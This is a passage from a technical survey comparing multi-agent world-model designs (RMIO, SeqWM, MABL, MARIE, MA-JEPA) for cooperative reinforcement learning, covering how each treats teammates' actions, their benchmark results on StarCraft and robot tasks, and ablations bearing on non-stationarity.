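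*RMIO*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), reduces the need for communication and handles observations that go missing during execution. Each agent normally acts on its own observations. If an agent's observation is lost, the agents exchange their recent observations and actions, and the model uses these to predict the missing one. A correction network then adjusts the prediction using the other agents' current observations. If another observation is lost soon afterwards, the affected agent can skip the exchange and estimate its teammates' actions from the shared policy network, because the policies no longer change during execution.

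The correction network learns from complete records in which the training procedure hides some observations. RMIO can therefore handle missing observations when the agents act, but its training data must be complete. With no observations missing, it had the highest average on all eight StarCraft maps and four simulated-robot tasks, ahead of MAMBA, MAG and model-free methods. RMIO also smooths the rewards, adds a second replay buffer and gives the policies memory, so these scores don't show how much sharing information helped. Shi and colleagues report that it also outperformed existing methods when some agents lost their observations for ten steps at a time.

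### Passing predictions down a line

*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SeqWM, a system in which agents plan one after another, each with its own model. The first agent tries out many action sequences in its model, chooses a good one and sends its plan and predicted trajectory to the second. The second agent uses both as extra inputs when it plans, then passes both agents' plans on. Each agent's model is local, while the joint information is in the messages, which the agents need during both training and execution.

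For two agents, an exact way to predict the joint observation in sequence would be

P(o¹',o²'|h,a) = P(o¹'|h,a) × P(o²'|o¹',h,a),

where h is the joint history and a is the joint action. The first factor depends on both agents' actions, but the first agent's model receives only its own. Its correct predictions therefore change as the second agent learns. In a longer line, only the last agent's model receives everyone's actions.

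Whether a model drifts can therefore depend on the order. In the lamp example, if the switcher comes first, the watcher's model receives a message about the press. Otherwise, it is an ordinary per-agent model. Zhao and colleagues shuffle the order during training and sometimes drop messages. This prepares the models for communication failures, but it also means that they often have to predict without some of the other agents' actions.

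In simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as throwing and catching an object or opening a bottle, SeqWM learned faster and reached higher returns than four other methods, including MARIE and MAPPO, a widely used model-free method. In two tasks for four-legged robots, passing through a narrow gate and herding another robot, it approached a 100% success rate early in training. It also worked on two physical robots. In a simulated version of the gate task, five robots queued in an orderly way, but most of the results come from pairs, so there is little evidence of how SeqWM performs with long sequences of agents.

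### Joint parts used only in training

MABL avoids communication during execution by giving each agent's model two levels. The upper level is a global latent state, which the model learns from the central state and a memory of past states and joint actions. The lower level is an agent latent state. In imagined rollouts, the upper level feeds into the lower one, so other agents' actions affect each agent's predicted observations. During execution, each agent computes its lower-level state from its own history, without using the upper level.

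The reward predictor is a partial exception because it takes only lower-level information, which during model training comes from one agent's own observations and actions. If these don't reveal what the teammates did, the reward predictions can drift. Venugopal and colleagues chose this design because it performed better overall.

MABL was tested on five StarCraft maps, two Flatland tasks and two simulated humanoid robots, with three runs each. It had the highest average on eight of the nine tasks among methods that don't share data during execution. It also matched or beat both MAMBA and MAG on seven tasks, although those methods let agents use one another's observations while acting.

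MARIE makes the split differently, using one Transformer, shared by all the agents, to predict each agent's next observation from that agent's own sequence. A second network pools all the agents' current observations and actions into a summary for each agent. These summaries are the extra tokens in the sequences, so each prediction also depends on the other agents' actions. The policies use only reconstructed observations, so the agents don't need the pooling network or the Transformer when they act. However, rollouts start from a stored joint observation, so if something important is hidden, the early predictions have little history from which to infer it.

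Across four seeds, MARIE had the highest or joint-highest median win rate on 12 of 13 StarCraft maps. The baselines were two model-based methods, including MAMBA, and three model-free ones. MARIE's largest gain over MAMBA was on a map where three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Its win rate there was 88.6%, compared with 10.5% for MAMBA. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used a different loss for predicting rewards on that map and found that the result was quite sensitive to this choice.

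MA-JEPA, the 2026 system by Kaplowitz and colleagues, predicts embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise observations, instead of the observations themselves. An imagined step works like this:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its local state, which summarises its own history.
2. Each agent's local network updates its history with that action.
3. A joint predictor takes all the local states and actions, and predicts the embedding of each agent's next observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.
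4. Each agent combines its predicted embedding with its updated history to form its next local state.

When the agents act, the embedding of a real observation replaces the prediction in step 4, and the joint predictor isn't needed. The policy receives the same kind of local state in both cases, so it doesn't learn to rely on central information. Unlike in MABL, the reward prediction also depends on every agent's actions.

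Some of MA-JEPA's training targets can still drift because they depend on how an agent's teammates behave. One auxiliary task is to predict an agent's next embedding from that agent's own history alone. Others are to predict two, four and eight steps ahead from the current joint action and the agent's own later actions, without its teammates' later actions. These tasks help shape the local states but don't generate rollouts, so drift would affect the rollouts only indirectly.

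Kaplowitz and colleagues compared MA-JEPA with three model-free methods and DMAWM, another 2026 design, which also uses a shared environment model to generate rollouts. The table gives average win rates over up to three seeds:

| StarCraft map | Agents | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 | 100,000 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| 3s_vs_4z | 3 | 100,000 | 74.0% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
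| 2s3z | 5 | 100,000 | 78.7% | 88.0% | 31.3% |
| so_many_baneling | 7 | 100,000 | 95.0% | 99.5% | 77.0% |
| 8m | 8 | 100,000 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 83.0% |
| MMM | 10 | 100,000 | 91.0% | 90.0% | 20.7% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 200,000 | 78.3% | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| corridor | 6 | 400,000 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

At least up to ten agents, the type of task seems to affect MA-JEPA's win rate more than the size of the team. It won 91% of games with ten agents but only 74% on 3s_vs_4z, where three agents have to repeatedly approach the enemy, hit it and retreat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this cycle lasts well beyond the model's five-step rollouts.

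### What happens without the joint part

As with MARCO, high scores alone don't show that a design reduces non-stationarity. Only three of these six designs come with a test that removes the joint part and leaves most of the rest unchanged:

| Design | Joint part used when acting? | Do the others' actions enter the prediction? | Result without the joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
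| MAG | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| SeqWM | Yes | Only those of agents earlier in the line | Lower performance and larger prediction errors |
| MABL | No | Yes, but not directly in the reward | Lower win rates on three maps |
| MARIE | No | Yes | Similar with three agents, worse with more |
| MA-JEPA | No | Yes | Not tested |

MA-JEPA's ablations change which errors train the local states but keep the joint predictor throughout.

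Removing MABL's upper level leaves each agent with a separate copy of DreamerV2. The win rate fell from 83% to 4% with three Stalkers against four Zealots, from 31% to 14% against five Zealots, and from 52% to 5% on the corridor map. The change also removes global information from the critic, so the model's predictions may account for only part of these losses.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested MARIE with only the pooled information removed. This made little difference with three agents, but win rates dropped noticeably on maps with more agents. That fits the theory, since a per-agent model has to average over more when there are more teammates. But the change also removes the teammates' observations, which may show enemies that the agent can't see. Missing that information makes predictions worse even if no agent is learning.

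Zhao and colleagues' experiment with SeqWM shows how large that effect can be. They trained sequential, centralised and per-agent models of the bottle-opening task on 50,000 steps of random actions, using the same number of parameters for each. The sequential and centralised models had similarly low errors, while the per-agent model's errors were much higher. The agents weren't learning while they collected these data, so drift didn't cause the gap. The result also shows that a centralised model can work well for two agents, even with many observations and continuous actions.

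In a separate test, SeqWM without shared plans performed worse than the full system but better than a version that had messages but no environment model. Zhao and colleagues explain that the per-agent models implicitly learn how the other agents tend to respond. This dependence on partners' behaviour causes drift, but it can also help an agent plan while those partners remain predictable.

Comparisons between designs don't separate these effects either. With three Stalkers against four Zealots and 100,000 steps, published win rates are about 24–28% for MAMBA, 30% for MAG, 64% for MARIE, 74% for MA-JEPA and 83% for MABL. All five use other agents' actions, so their other differences must matter a lot. Test conditions also vary. On the eight-Marine map, QMIX won 22% of games after 100,000 steps in Egorov and Shpilman's experiments and 83% in those of Kaplowitz and colleagues.

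A per-agent model can even score higher than one that shares information between agents. On the five-train Flatland task, Venugopal and colleagues recorded an average score of 40 for separate DreamerV2 models, compared with 29 for MAMBA and 19 for MAG. With ten trains, MAMBA scored highest at 29, followed by DreamerV2 at 22 and MAG at 13. The scores varied widely, so the order is uncertain, but the benefit of sharing information evidently didn't always outweigh the difficulty of learning from it.

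Researchers could measure drift in these designs with the frozen-policy comparison from the rock-paper-scissors example. They could also train a centralised model on the same fresh data to see how much of the remaining error comes from missing information.
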